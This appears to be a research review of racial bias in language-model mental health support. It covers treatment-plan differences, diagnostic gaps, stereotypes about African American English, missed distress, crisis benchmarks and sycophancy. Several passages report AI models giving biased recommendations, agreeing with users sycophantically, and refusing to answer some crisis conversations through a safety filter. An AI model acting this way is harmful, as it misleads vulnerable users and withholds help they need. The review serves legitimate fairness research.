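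Claude suggested guardianship for depression only when the case stated that the patient was Black. Guardianship allows someone else to make legal decisions for a person whom a court considers unable to make them. This is an extreme response to depression, which most people recover from without losing any rights. It also resembles a pattern in human care that Yesha, Orezzoli and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Digital Mental Health Through an Intersectional Lens*, where Black patients have high rates of coercive treatment such as compulsory hospitalization. In anxiety cases, Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down on alcohol when the case stated that the patient was Black. The advice is sensible for many anxious people, but the difference in emphasis is a problem.

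These examples are less conclusive than they look because each model apparently answered each version of a case only once. Four models, 10 cases and three versions make 120 combinations, and the raters scored 120 answers. If each model recommended medication for the ADHD case 80 percent of the time regardless of race, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least two of the four would include it in the first answer and omit it in the answer about a Black patient. With 10 cases and several recommendations in each, a few such coincidences would be likely. But if the models recommended medication 98 percent of the time, the chance would be well under 1 percent. Repeated runs would have shown which rate is closer to the truth.

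The overall direction of the differences is better evidence. If they were due to chance, the plan for the Black patient should be better about as often as it is worse, and the raters found that it was often worse. But that finding depends on two people's judgment, and the study's abstract does not say they were unaware of which version they were reading.

The study also compared Black patients only with patients of unstated race, so it cannot show whether stating that a patient is White would have changed the plans too. The ADHD, guardianship and alcohol examples all come from the version that stated race outright. If a model's plans change when any race is stated, some of the differences the raters saw may not be specific to Black patients.

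### Later tests of psychiatric diagnosis

A much larger test, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026), did compare Black and White patients directly. It gave 1,152 short cases to 10 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each case began with the patient's race, gender, age, income, English proficiency and type of community. Half the cases then described unmistakable anorexia. The other half were ambiguous, with weight loss and reduced eating alongside signs of depression such as social withdrawal. The models had to reply with a single diagnosis.

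In the clear cases, the 10 models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 62 percent of Black patients and 24.8 percent of White patients, and anorexia in 15.6 percent of Black patients and 25.4 percent of White patients. All 10 models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients. Paying for a better model did not reliably reduce the racial gap, which was largest in Mistral's advanced model and smallest in Meta's basic one.

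The paper describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.09). Going by the percentages, they were 2.5 times as likely.

The racial gap in that average comes entirely from women. Among men, the models diagnosed depression more often in White patients. They never diagnosed it in White women in 720 attempts, so they must have diagnosed it in about half of the White men. Black men had roughly half the odds of White men (odds ratio 0.48), which implies a rate of about a third. For the overall Black rate to be 62 percent, the models must then have diagnosed depression in about 90 percent of Black women.

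The 10 models disagreed about much else, so it is surprising that none of them ever diagnosed depression in a White woman. McCalla and colleagues write that the clinical text was identical for every group, and they have posted all the cases online. Other researchers should check those cases before relying on the size of the effect.

Neither diagnosis was clearly right in the ambiguous cases. In one example, the patient has a flat mood and denies preoccupation with food or weight, so depression is a reasonable conclusion. But the conclusion depended on race, so a Black woman with anorexia could receive treatment for depression while her eating disorder gets worse.

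The difference between clear and ambiguous cases may explain why the *npj Digital Medicine* study found more bias in treatment than in diagnosis. When the symptoms all point to one illness, race is unlikely to affect the diagnosis, but it could still affect the choice of treatment because there are usually several acceptable options.

Pendse and colleagues found subtler differences. Between October 2023 and June 2025, they tested six models on 97 psychiatric training cases, changing names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. They looked more closely at GPT-4o, the most accurate model, which made at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8 percent of cases. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by race, but in 70.3 percent of cases it added diagnoses that were not in the answer key. It diagnosed antisocial behavior only in patients of color, and it used words like "disruptive"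 more often for Black men. Such labels could affect how the next clinician treats the patient, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

### Larger tests in other areas of medicine

The evidence from before 2025 was mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias. In one, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, but in another, GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race.

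In 2025, Omar and colleagues published a far larger test, with nine models, 1,000 emergency cases and 32 versions of each. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than patients in the comparison group. The differences had no basis in clinical guidelines. The effect was largest for some LGBTQIA+ groups, for whom the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a statement from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, says the models "occasionally" changed their decisions.

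Poverty may matter more than race for some of these recommendations. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a test of 10 models on patients with digestive complaints. The models had higher odds of recommending a mental health assessment for homeless patients of every race, including Black patients (odds ratio 1.63), and for unemployed (1.48) and low-income patients (1.49). Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to be poor, so a bias against poor patients would affect them disproportionately even if a model ignored race.

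Newer tests have found less difference by race. A test published in February 2026 found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of about half of emergencies. According to the news site Medical Brief, the patient's race had no significant effect on its advice, although the results did not rule out a clinically important difference.

Young and Matthews carried out the most careful test of racial bias, but they studied pain, not psychiatric care. Bias is plausible there because human clinicians give Black patients less pain treatment. In November 2026, they gave 17 models six emergency cases, and gave most of those models another 50 cases written by a clinician. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, identified either by a label or only by a name. The researchers used several names for each group so that an unusual response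 to one name would not be mistaken for a response to race. They also measured how often each model gave different answers to the same prompt.

The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with White male patients. If race and sex made no difference, about 69 of these would look significant by chance at the 5 percent level. After the researchers corrected for this across the whole set, no difference was significant. When they corrected within each model separately, a few differences remained, and those favored Black patients. On the clinician-written cases, nearly all differences in estimated pain were smaller than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale.

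The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models. The opioid results were less precise than those for pain ratings, and the first part of the study could not rule out racial differences of about 20 percentage points.

Very large tests can detect differences too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) analyzed 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended more invasive treatment for Black patients than for White ones, a difference that was statistically significant but only 0.016 points on the study's scale.

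### Whether the gap has shrunk

These studies don't establish that newer models are less biased, because they differ in too many ways besides the age of the models. McCalla and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and none from the GPT-5 or Gemini families. They used ambiguous psychiatric cases and opened each with a list of the patient's demographic characteristics, which may have made identity more prominent. Young and Matthews tested newer models, but they indicated the patient's identity with a brief label or a name, and their cases came from a different branch of medicine.

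The format of their test could also hide some kinds of bias. The models filled in a few fixed fields, such as a pain rating and a dose, and the researchers did not analyze the models' short explanations, so the results would not have shown an unprompted suggestion of guardianship. The commercial models they chose, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small and cheap rather than the most capable available.

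No published study appears to have tested the models people use now by repeating the *npj Digital Medicine* comparison of full treatment plans. It would not be hard for researchers to give each model the same 10 cases, add a version with a White patient, collect 50 answers to each version, and remove names and racial terms before clinicians score them. Four models and four versions of each case would produce 8,000 answers. Clinicians could score a random sample, and a computer could check the rest for specific recommendations such as medication or guardianship.

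### When race is relevant to treatment

A model's answer for a Black patient can differ without being worse. A clinician might reasonably ask a depressed Black patient about experiences of racism or offer to help find a Black therapist. A rater who treated every difference as bias would penalize a model for doing the same.

Fields, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* that psychiatric AI needs more information about race. They point to research in which prediction models were less accurate for Black people than for White people, even when researchers trained them only on data from Black people. They suggest that exposure to racism varies widely among Black Americans and makes their health harder to predict. They think removing race from the data would not solve this, but they consider a racial label too crude and would rather measure the stress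 that racism causes.

This view has some practical support. George Mason University (2026) reports that a tool its researchers built to recommend antidepressants made better recommendations when it accounted for race and other factors particularly relevant to African American patients. The tool bases its recommendations on patients' medical histories, so the result is little evidence of how a chatbot should respond to the word "Black" in a message.

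This objection is a good reason to examine what changed in an answer instead of just counting changes. It does not justify the more troubling results, because being Black does not make medication less appropriate for ADHD or guardianship more appropriate for depression.

### From a clinician's case to a private conversation

Most of these tests imitate a clinician asking about a patient. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) observes the same of research on psychiatric bias in general. The people in Word In Black's survey are more likely to be writing about themselves, often without knowing what illness, if any, they have. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that whoever writes a tidy clinical case has already partly assessed the patient.

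Models treat users differently depending on their role. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) gave 41 models the same 19 cases in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. It did not vary race. One case involved binge-eating disorder, for which US regulators have approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine.

| Percent of answers | Clinician asks | Caregiver asks | Patient asks |
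|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend lisdexamfetamine when asked a general question | 92 | 36 | 18 |
| Recommend lisdexamfetamine when asked about medication | 91 | 83 | 79 |
| Advise consulting a professional (all cases) | 66 | 95 | 95 |

The patient versions were in casual language with misspellings and usually did not name the disorder, so the models may have been responding partly to the writing. A racial difference in advice to clinicians may not carry over to patients. If a model rarely mentions a drug to any patient who asks a general question, it can't mention that drug much less often to Black patients than to White ones. The difference could be larger when patients ask about medication directly.

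The possible harms also differ between psychiatrists and people using a chatbot at home. A chatbot that suggests guardianship to a psychiatrist could influence a decision about someone's legal rights, while a person at home will probably ignore the suggestion. A psychiatrist will notice if an ADHD treatment plan omits medication, but someone without a psychiatrist may never learn that medication was an option.

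A chatbot may also have no indication that a user is Black. Clinical notes often state a patient's race, but a message about trouble sleeping usually doesn't, although the model might infer it from the user's name or writing style. Without such cues, the kind of bias found in the *npj Digital Medicine* examples, which appeared when the case stated race, would have little to trigger it.

Conversations in which users reveal their race are often the hardest to test. Someone who describes a racist remark from a manager reveals their race and their problem in the same sentence, so researchers cannot change the person's race without also changing the problem.

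## Tests of whether AI misreads how Black Americans write

The way Black people write may affect a chatbot's answer even if they never mention their race. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent rules. In "he be walking to school," for example, "be" means he walks regularly, not that he is walking now. Some of the text used to train language models mocks people who talk this way, so a model can link the grammar to a stereotype without identifying the writer's race.

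News coverage tends to merge three claims: that language models associate African American English with negative stereotypes, that they miss distress in what Black people write, and that they give Black people worse support. Word In Black's June article, for instance, described a study of stereotypes, then warned that a chatbot's help for a depressed Black teenager could be biased too. That may be right, but a model could rate a writer as uneducated and still give good advice about panic attacks, or reply warmly and miss a hint of suicide. The evidence for stereotypes is strong, while the evidence for missed distress is weaker and mostly comes from older or smaller systems. Hardly anyone has tested whether writing in African American English leads to worse support.

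### Signs of race in a message

A user's name, the subject of a message and its dialect can all hint at race, but models rarely infer it from these clues when researchers ask them to. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports how often three models identified a user as Black. GPT-5.2 did so for 99.3 percent of prompts in which users said they were Black, but for only 9.7 percent of prompts in which dialect was the clue. The figure ranged from 8.6 to 35.6 percent for names and was below 2 percent for conversational context.

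The topics a user writes about can occasionally reveal the user's race. In an example from *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 inferred that a woman was Black because her post mentioned knotless braids.

A model can react to the way someone writes without connecting it to race, so the low figure for dialect does not rule out bias. Each kind of clue therefore needs its own test. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. They also cite a test in hiring, lending and medical triage that found no significant differences in 36 planned comparisons after correction. Because that test varied only applicants' names, it is weak evidence that models treat dialect fairly.

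### Stereotypes about the writer

In the best-known study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a method in which linguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners what they think of the speakers.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same meaning. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real." Its standard version begins "I am so happy" and ends "because they feel too real." The researchers put each version in an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be," and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent."

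Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the African American English version of a tweet and 1 percent after the other version, a ratio of 2. One pair could differ by chance. But if the ratio averages above 1 across thousands of tweets and several wordings of the prompt, the model associates laziness with the dialect, even though the researchers never mentioned race.

GPT-2 and two other early models most strongly associated African American English with words such as "ignorant," "lazy" and "stupid." Across all the models, the associations most resembled the stereotypes that a 1933 study of racial attitudes recorded in White-majority America, but were even more negative. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or psychologist.

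In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text from the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the researchers said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively. Because no court works this way, these figures are useful for measuring prejudice but not for predicting verdicts.

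When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the newer models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, produced only positive words, such as "brilliant," but their associations with the dialect were all negative. Developers had trained both models to produce more of the answers that human raters preferred. Raters can easily spot an openly racist sentence, but they are much less likely to notice that a model rates someone as lazy because of a verb the person used. Larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did, but were more prejudiced against it.

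Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text containing errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard writing did not adequately explain these results.

The finding still holds for newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. All 19 were less likely to call the writer educated when the text was in African American English, by an average of 69 percentage points. Sixteen were less likely to call the writer intelligent, and the average drop across all 19 was 18 points. All 19 were more likely to detect anger, by an average of 15 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

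Informality may explain some of these results, since many people would describe any casual message as less educated in tone. Törnberg did not include casual standard English or another dialect for comparison. Informality is a weaker justification for the lower intelligence ratings.

Törnberg found the same contrast between obvious and hidden signs of race. All 19 models were slightly more likely to call a person hireable if the person's name was associated with Black Americans (by 3 points on average), but less likely if the text was in African American English (by 31 points). Developers know that researchers check for bias against Black names in hiring and may have overcorrected for it. Similarly, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still drew on stereotypes when they wrote as Black Americans, but in an extremely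 positive tone.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate tweets from the *Nature* study on 12 traits. The gap between dialects was larger when a model was given both versions together than when it rated them separately. The larger gap matters for software that ranks job applicants, but a chatbot usually answers one person at a time, so the smaller gap is more relevant to mental health support.

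Kondapally and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for traits such as intelligence and politeness when the model rated tweets separately, but helped inconsistently when it compared them. Instructing a model to be fair often helped too, though less reliably.

A lasting fix may have to start earlier in training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major training datasets are in African American English. Developers also use reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers so that it learns which ones to prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often scored text in African American English lower and steered conversations toward standard English. The models also agreed with human preferences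 about 4 percentage points less often, on average, when the text was in African American English.

### Whether AI notices distress

Psychologists had long known that depressed people tend to use "I," "me" and "my" more often, and some researchers hoped to use such patterns to screen for depression online. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, *PNAS*), a second study from 2024, tested whether the patterns apply to Black Americans.

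Researchers recruited 868 people, half Black and half White, and matched the two groups on age and gender. Participants shared their Facebook posts and answered a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. Among White participants, those with more severe depression used "I" more often and used more language about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging. Among Black participants, none of these patterns was associated with depression.

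A program that learns from mostly White users will learn to look for these words. Suppose two Black women use "I" equally often, and only one is depressed. If the program relies on that word, it will give both the same score and miss the woman who needs help. It could also raise false alarms, because Black participants used "I" more, whether or not they were depressed. The problem is realistic because, as Rai said in the Chicago Crusader's *Language of Depression Among Black Americans is Not the Same*, earlier programs learned from Twitter and Reddit, where White men are overrepresented.

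Training on Black users' posts did not solve the problem. The researchers trained one program on each group's posts and tested both programs on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual depression scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
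| Black participants' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The predictions of the program trained on White participants' posts accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in depression scores among White participants and less than 2 percent among Black participants, based on the squared correlations. With 434 people in each group, the margins of error put the correlation between about 0.31 and 0.47 for White participants and between 0.04 and 0.22 for Black participants, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Rai told Science News, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, that the team reran the experiment many times because they thought they had made a mistake.

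It is unclear why the program failed. Rai suggested to the University of Pennsylvania's medical news service that programs may need more data from Black users, or that stigma may keep Black people from showing signs of depression on social media (Otto, 2024, *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models*).

In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, and someone who expects both racism and stigma has good reason to keep depression out of them. The same person might be open with a chatbot, which seems less likely to judge. De Freitas also pointed out that the programs were primitive for their time. They relied on word counts, groups of related words and an early language model trained on books and Wikipedia.

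These are strong objections to applying the study to ChatGPT. Chatbot users often say outright that they feel depressed, so the chatbot doesn't need to count pronouns. The study is more relevant to users who only hint at how they feel. De Freitas notes that many apps respond better to explicit statements about self-harm than to vague ones, and *SAFE-Teen* (2026) found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52 percent of simulated conversations with teenagers. If stigma makes some Black users more indirect, this weakness would affect them more. *SAFE-Teen* left tests of racial fairness to future research.

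Nobody seems to have repeated the *PNAS* comparison with a current chatbot. A later paper on depression and storytelling, *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, still calls the evidence for the racial difference "emerging."

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how well several programs detected emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only Black annotators who spoke African American English decided which emotions were present in tweets with many features of the dialect. GPT-4o mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in these tweets as in the others, and missed joy four times as often. Most of the better programs, including GPT-4o mini, missed sadness 1.3 to 1.5 times as often.

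The result for sadness matters most for mental health support, though it is the least striking of the three. The result for anger could matter too, since a grieving person misread as angry may get advice about controlling their temper. But the labels treated as correct came from just three Black annotators, with one or two labeling each tweet, and people often disagree about what emotion a tweet expresses.

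The same study tested Latimer, a version of GPT with additional training on sources such as oral histories and community publications. It had slightly smaller gaps, wrongly detecting anger 2.6 times as often in dialect and missing joy 3.5 times as often. This suggests broader training text helps a little.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, analyzed 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US support service. To protect the texters' privacy, they used a model small enough to run on their own computers. One texter, writing in dialect, said she felt "so alone" and that only her son understood she was hurting. The model labeled the message "hopeful," apparently because it mentioned someone who understood.

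Such mistakes may be uncommon, because few of the messages contained much dialect. An automated classifier labeled African American English the most likely variety in about 6 percent of texts, and did so with at least 80 percent confidence in fewer than 1 percent. Black people in crisis may often write in fairly standard English, at least to a stranger. If so, a bias triggered by dialect would affect far fewer conversations than the number of Black users suggests, though it could affect some of those users in almost every conversation.

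Current models can recognize the grammar of African American English well. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models could find five grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be walking," in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with Black speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 out of 1 when it reasoned before answering and 0.69 when it did not, on a measure that combines how many of the features a model finds with how often the ones it identifies are correct. Recognizing a verb form is easier than recognizing despair, but a model that misses the grammar can easily misunderstand the message.

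### Whether Black users get worse support

Gabriel and colleagues came closest to answering this for an older model, GPT-4. They collected posts from mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4 guess each poster's race and write a reply. A separate program scored the replies for empathy, based on warmth, understanding and interest in the person's experience. Replies to posters whom GPT-4 labeled as Black scored 2 to 13 percent lower than replies to posters whose race it could not guess.

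The comparison included 253 posts from supposedly Black authors, 520 from authors of unknown race and only 47 from supposedly White authors. The posts also differed in content. GPT-4 described the post about knotless braids as humorous, and a humorous post calls for less sympathy than one about losing a parent. Human replies on Reddit showed a similar gap, scoring about 11 percent lower for supposedly Black authors than for supposedly White ones. Both people and GPT-4 may have been responding partly to what the posts were about.

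A more controlled version of the test supports this explanation. The researchers took 11 posts with no signs of race and added either a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a hint such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's empathy scores varied little, and stating that the poster was Black did not consistently lower them. When the posts stated race, its replies scored 0.47 for Black women and 0.55 for White women, but 0.52 for Black men and 0.49 for White men.

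When the researchers told GPT-4 to take the author's race, gender and age into account, the differences between racial groups were no longer significant. Results for two other models were mixed.

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, ran a much larger controlled test in November. They took 1,307 posts about distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, none of which mentioned race, and added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to the start of each. Six models replied, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

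The models recognized the risk in suicidal posts and offered crisis contacts at nearly the same rates whatever identity the writer stated, with differences of less than 2 percentage points between the nine marginalized identities and the four majority ones. The published averages combine Black writers with groups such as immigrants and Muslims, but the researchers saw no clear pattern in the results for individual identities. Results differed far more between models. Phi-4-mini recognized the risk in about half of its replies, and Gemini in at least 96 percent.

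The models did explain the distress differently depending on the writer's stated identity. One post came from someone who had supported all their friends and felt alone after the closest one died. When no identity was stated, the model described a one-sided friendship. When the writer was identified as Black, it said the experience was especially common among Black people because others often expect them to be strong or happy, although the writer had not mentioned any of this.

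On one set of posts, Qwen3.5-9B attributed the distress to race in 12 percent of replies to Black writers, while it attributed distress to the writer's identity in 0.2 percent of replies to members of majority groups. For some Black users, the explanation would be correct and might make them feel understood. For others, it would replace their own account of a friend's death with a generalization about Black people. Detailed instructions written with a clinician reduced such explanations to below 1 percent of replies across all the marginalized groups, but the chatbots then acknowledged people's identities less in general.

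This test suggests that telling a newer model that the user is Black does not make it less likely to respond to a crisis. It cannot show what happens when someone writes in African American English, because the researchers left the wording of the posts unchanged. Two other studies give some reason for concern, though neither was about distress. De Timmerman and colleagues cite one in which models performed worse on reasoning problems after people rewrote the problems in African American English. Kondapally and colleagues cite another in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 understood messages in several varieties of English less well and so gave poorer replies.

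It is also unclear whether chatbots should answer in African American English. De Timmerman and colleagues found that models continuing a conversation used less of the dialect than the human speakers did. But they also cite a study in which people who speak the dialect liked chatbots less the more the chatbots used it. A reply in standard English can be good support if the chatbot has understood the message.

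Little evidence is available on Black users' own opinions of chatbots' replies. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), people rated chatbots' replies to someone with post-traumatic stress disorder. Non-White raters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 3.81 for empathy, compared with 3.53 from White raters. The difference was not statistically significant, only about a fifth of the participants were Black, and they were not rating replies to their own messages.

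### How to test the quality of support directly

A direct test would use real messages written in African American English by consenting Black people in distress. Other speakers of the dialect would translate each message into standard English and check that it was just as sad, urgent or ambiguous as the original. The researchers would remove any mention of race and send both versions to current chatbots many times. They would also send messages with spelling mistakes and others in a different dialect, to separate prejudice against African American English from trouble with unusual writing.

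Therapists and Black chatbot users would then rate the replies without knowing which version of the message had prompted each one. They would judge whether the chatbot had understood the problem, noticed any danger and given advice the person could use. About 700 messages in each version would usually be enough to detect a drop from 90 to 85 percent in how often a chatbot recognizes suicide risk. The conversations should continue for several turns, because a chatbot that misunderstands the first message may recover when the user corrects it.

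Messages about racism need a different comparison, such as replies from experienced Black therapists. Researchers could mix these with chatbots' replies to the same messages and have Black readers choose which they would rather receive.

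## Whether a chatbot can stand in for care, and proposals to limit or improve it

A chatbot that treated Black and White users alike could still be bad at helping both. Whether it can stand in for care also depends on what it replaces. To replace a good therapist, it has to be about as good. For the roughly six in ten Black adults with a mental illness who get no treatment in a given year, it only has to do more good than harm.

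### Evidence that chatbots help

The best test of whether a chatbot helps is a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to use it or not, then compare their symptoms. The best-known trial of a chatbot built on a language model tested Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers built for mental health treatment. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Among those with depression, average scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

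A waiting list is usually a weak comparison, because people given a new tool may feel better simply from expecting to. But it is fairly close to the situation of someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist. The trial is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored participants' messages so they could step in if someone was in danger, which no clinical team does for a person using ChatGPT at home.

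A trial of this size also provides little evidence about Black users. If 14 percent of the participants had been Black, matching the population, the trial would have included about 29 Black participants, or 15 in each group. Even if all 29 had depression, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be more than 4 points, larger than the 3.5-point benefit.

Most chatbots have no such evidence behind them. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) cites a widely quoted figure that only 16 percent of interventions using language-model chatbots have had rigorous tests of whether they work. The figure counts tests, so it doesn't show whether the other 84 percent work. Evidence of harm is also limited. SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review by Diel, Torous, Cuijpers and others, who found 119 papers on the mental health harms of these chatbots and listed 22 types of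 harm. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows how often chatbots' false statements, bias or excessive agreement occur in use, or how much they affect people.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's cognitive behavioral therapy sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt the techniques to the individual. The young Black man who called ChatGPT's advice on social anxiety "one-size-fits-all" made much the same complaint.

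Most people also don't use the tools that researchers design and test for therapy. Ueda and colleagues asked their 1,805 respondents to choose up to three sources of support they usually turn to. Of these, 343 people chose general AI tools and 111 chose mental health chatbots. More than 1,000 chose family, and more than 1,000 chose friends.

### How chatbots respond to a crisis

Nix reported in TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. The October article appears to be based on a test by the company Scale AI, which Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) describe in *DistressBench*. The test's results on referrals are less alarming than the headline, but some of its other results are more alarming.

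Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages for 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 things that a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians rewrote nearly nine in ten of the drafted items and added many more. If a checklist gives 20 points for naming a crisis line, 15 for asking whether the person has pills at hand, and 5 for not lecturing, a reply that does the first and third earns 25 of 40 points, or 62.5 percent.

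The researchers ran 25 models through every conversation three times. Three language models judged the replies, and at least one of them was also among the 25 tested. Their majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The median model received 71.4 percent of the points, the best 88.4 percent and the worst 41.2 percent.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this item |
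|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to practical help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harmful replies than at taking useful action. (The disclaimer result matters less than it looks, because the drafting software put a disclaimer item on every list.)

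When a model met every item for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one item on practical help 35.3 percent of the time. The rate was 15.9 percent for the strongest model and 69.6 percent for the weakest. But missing an item could mean giving a general hotline when the clinician wanted a specific service. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent and offered no route to human help in only 5.5 percent. Multiplying 35.3 percent by 5.5 percent suggests that a chatbot that fully recognizes a crisis fails to offer any route to human help about 2 percent of the time.

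That calculation leaves out the crises that models did not fully recognize. Running 25 models three times each on the 713 conversations that had both kinds of item should produce 53,475 replies. Models met every recognition item in 36,337 of them, or 68 percent, so "good at spotting distress" is a generous description. Some of the remaining replies probably came close, though, and clinicians agreed least about recognition, partly because they differed over whether a reply has to name the distress.

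One model gave no answer in 7.5 percent of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2 percent when the user's distress escalated, but only 0.8 percent in conversations about planning a suicide. A filter that reacts to agitation could be a particular problem for Black users, since other tests have found that models overestimate anger in African American English, though nobody appears to have tested whether this filter does the same.

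The models seem able to include the missing steps. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that included something the models had left out, the models usually still chose their own. Of their explanations about practical help, 39.4 percent defended the omission as correct. Leaving out a hotline number may sometimes be right, because it can feel like a brush-off to a person who wants to talk. But users who aren't given the number may not already know it, since most Black adults in KFF's 2023 survey had heard little or nothing about the 988 crisis line.

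The scores are an imperfect measure of care. Longer replies had more chances to satisfy the checklist, and adjusting for length moved the top model down to seventh place. The example replies written by clinicians scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians had the checklist in front of them, so that figure doesn't show how a counselor would do in a live chat. The conversations were also short, and most had three or fewer user messages.

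The company Mpathic tested six leading models on 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

### Why agreement can please and still harm

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, chatbots tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. A person who says that all their coworkers despise them may feel understood if a chatbot agrees. A cognitive behavioral therapist would ask what makes them think so, because the belief may be false and may be part of what keeps them depressed.

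The problem is more complicated when someone describes racism. Many of the Black adults in Popowski and colleagues' study feared that a therapist would doubt or dismiss their accounts, so a chatbot that immediately accepts what they say is appealing. Accepting it may well be right, but a chatbot that tends to agree with users may also agree when the same person later says that their family would be better off without them.

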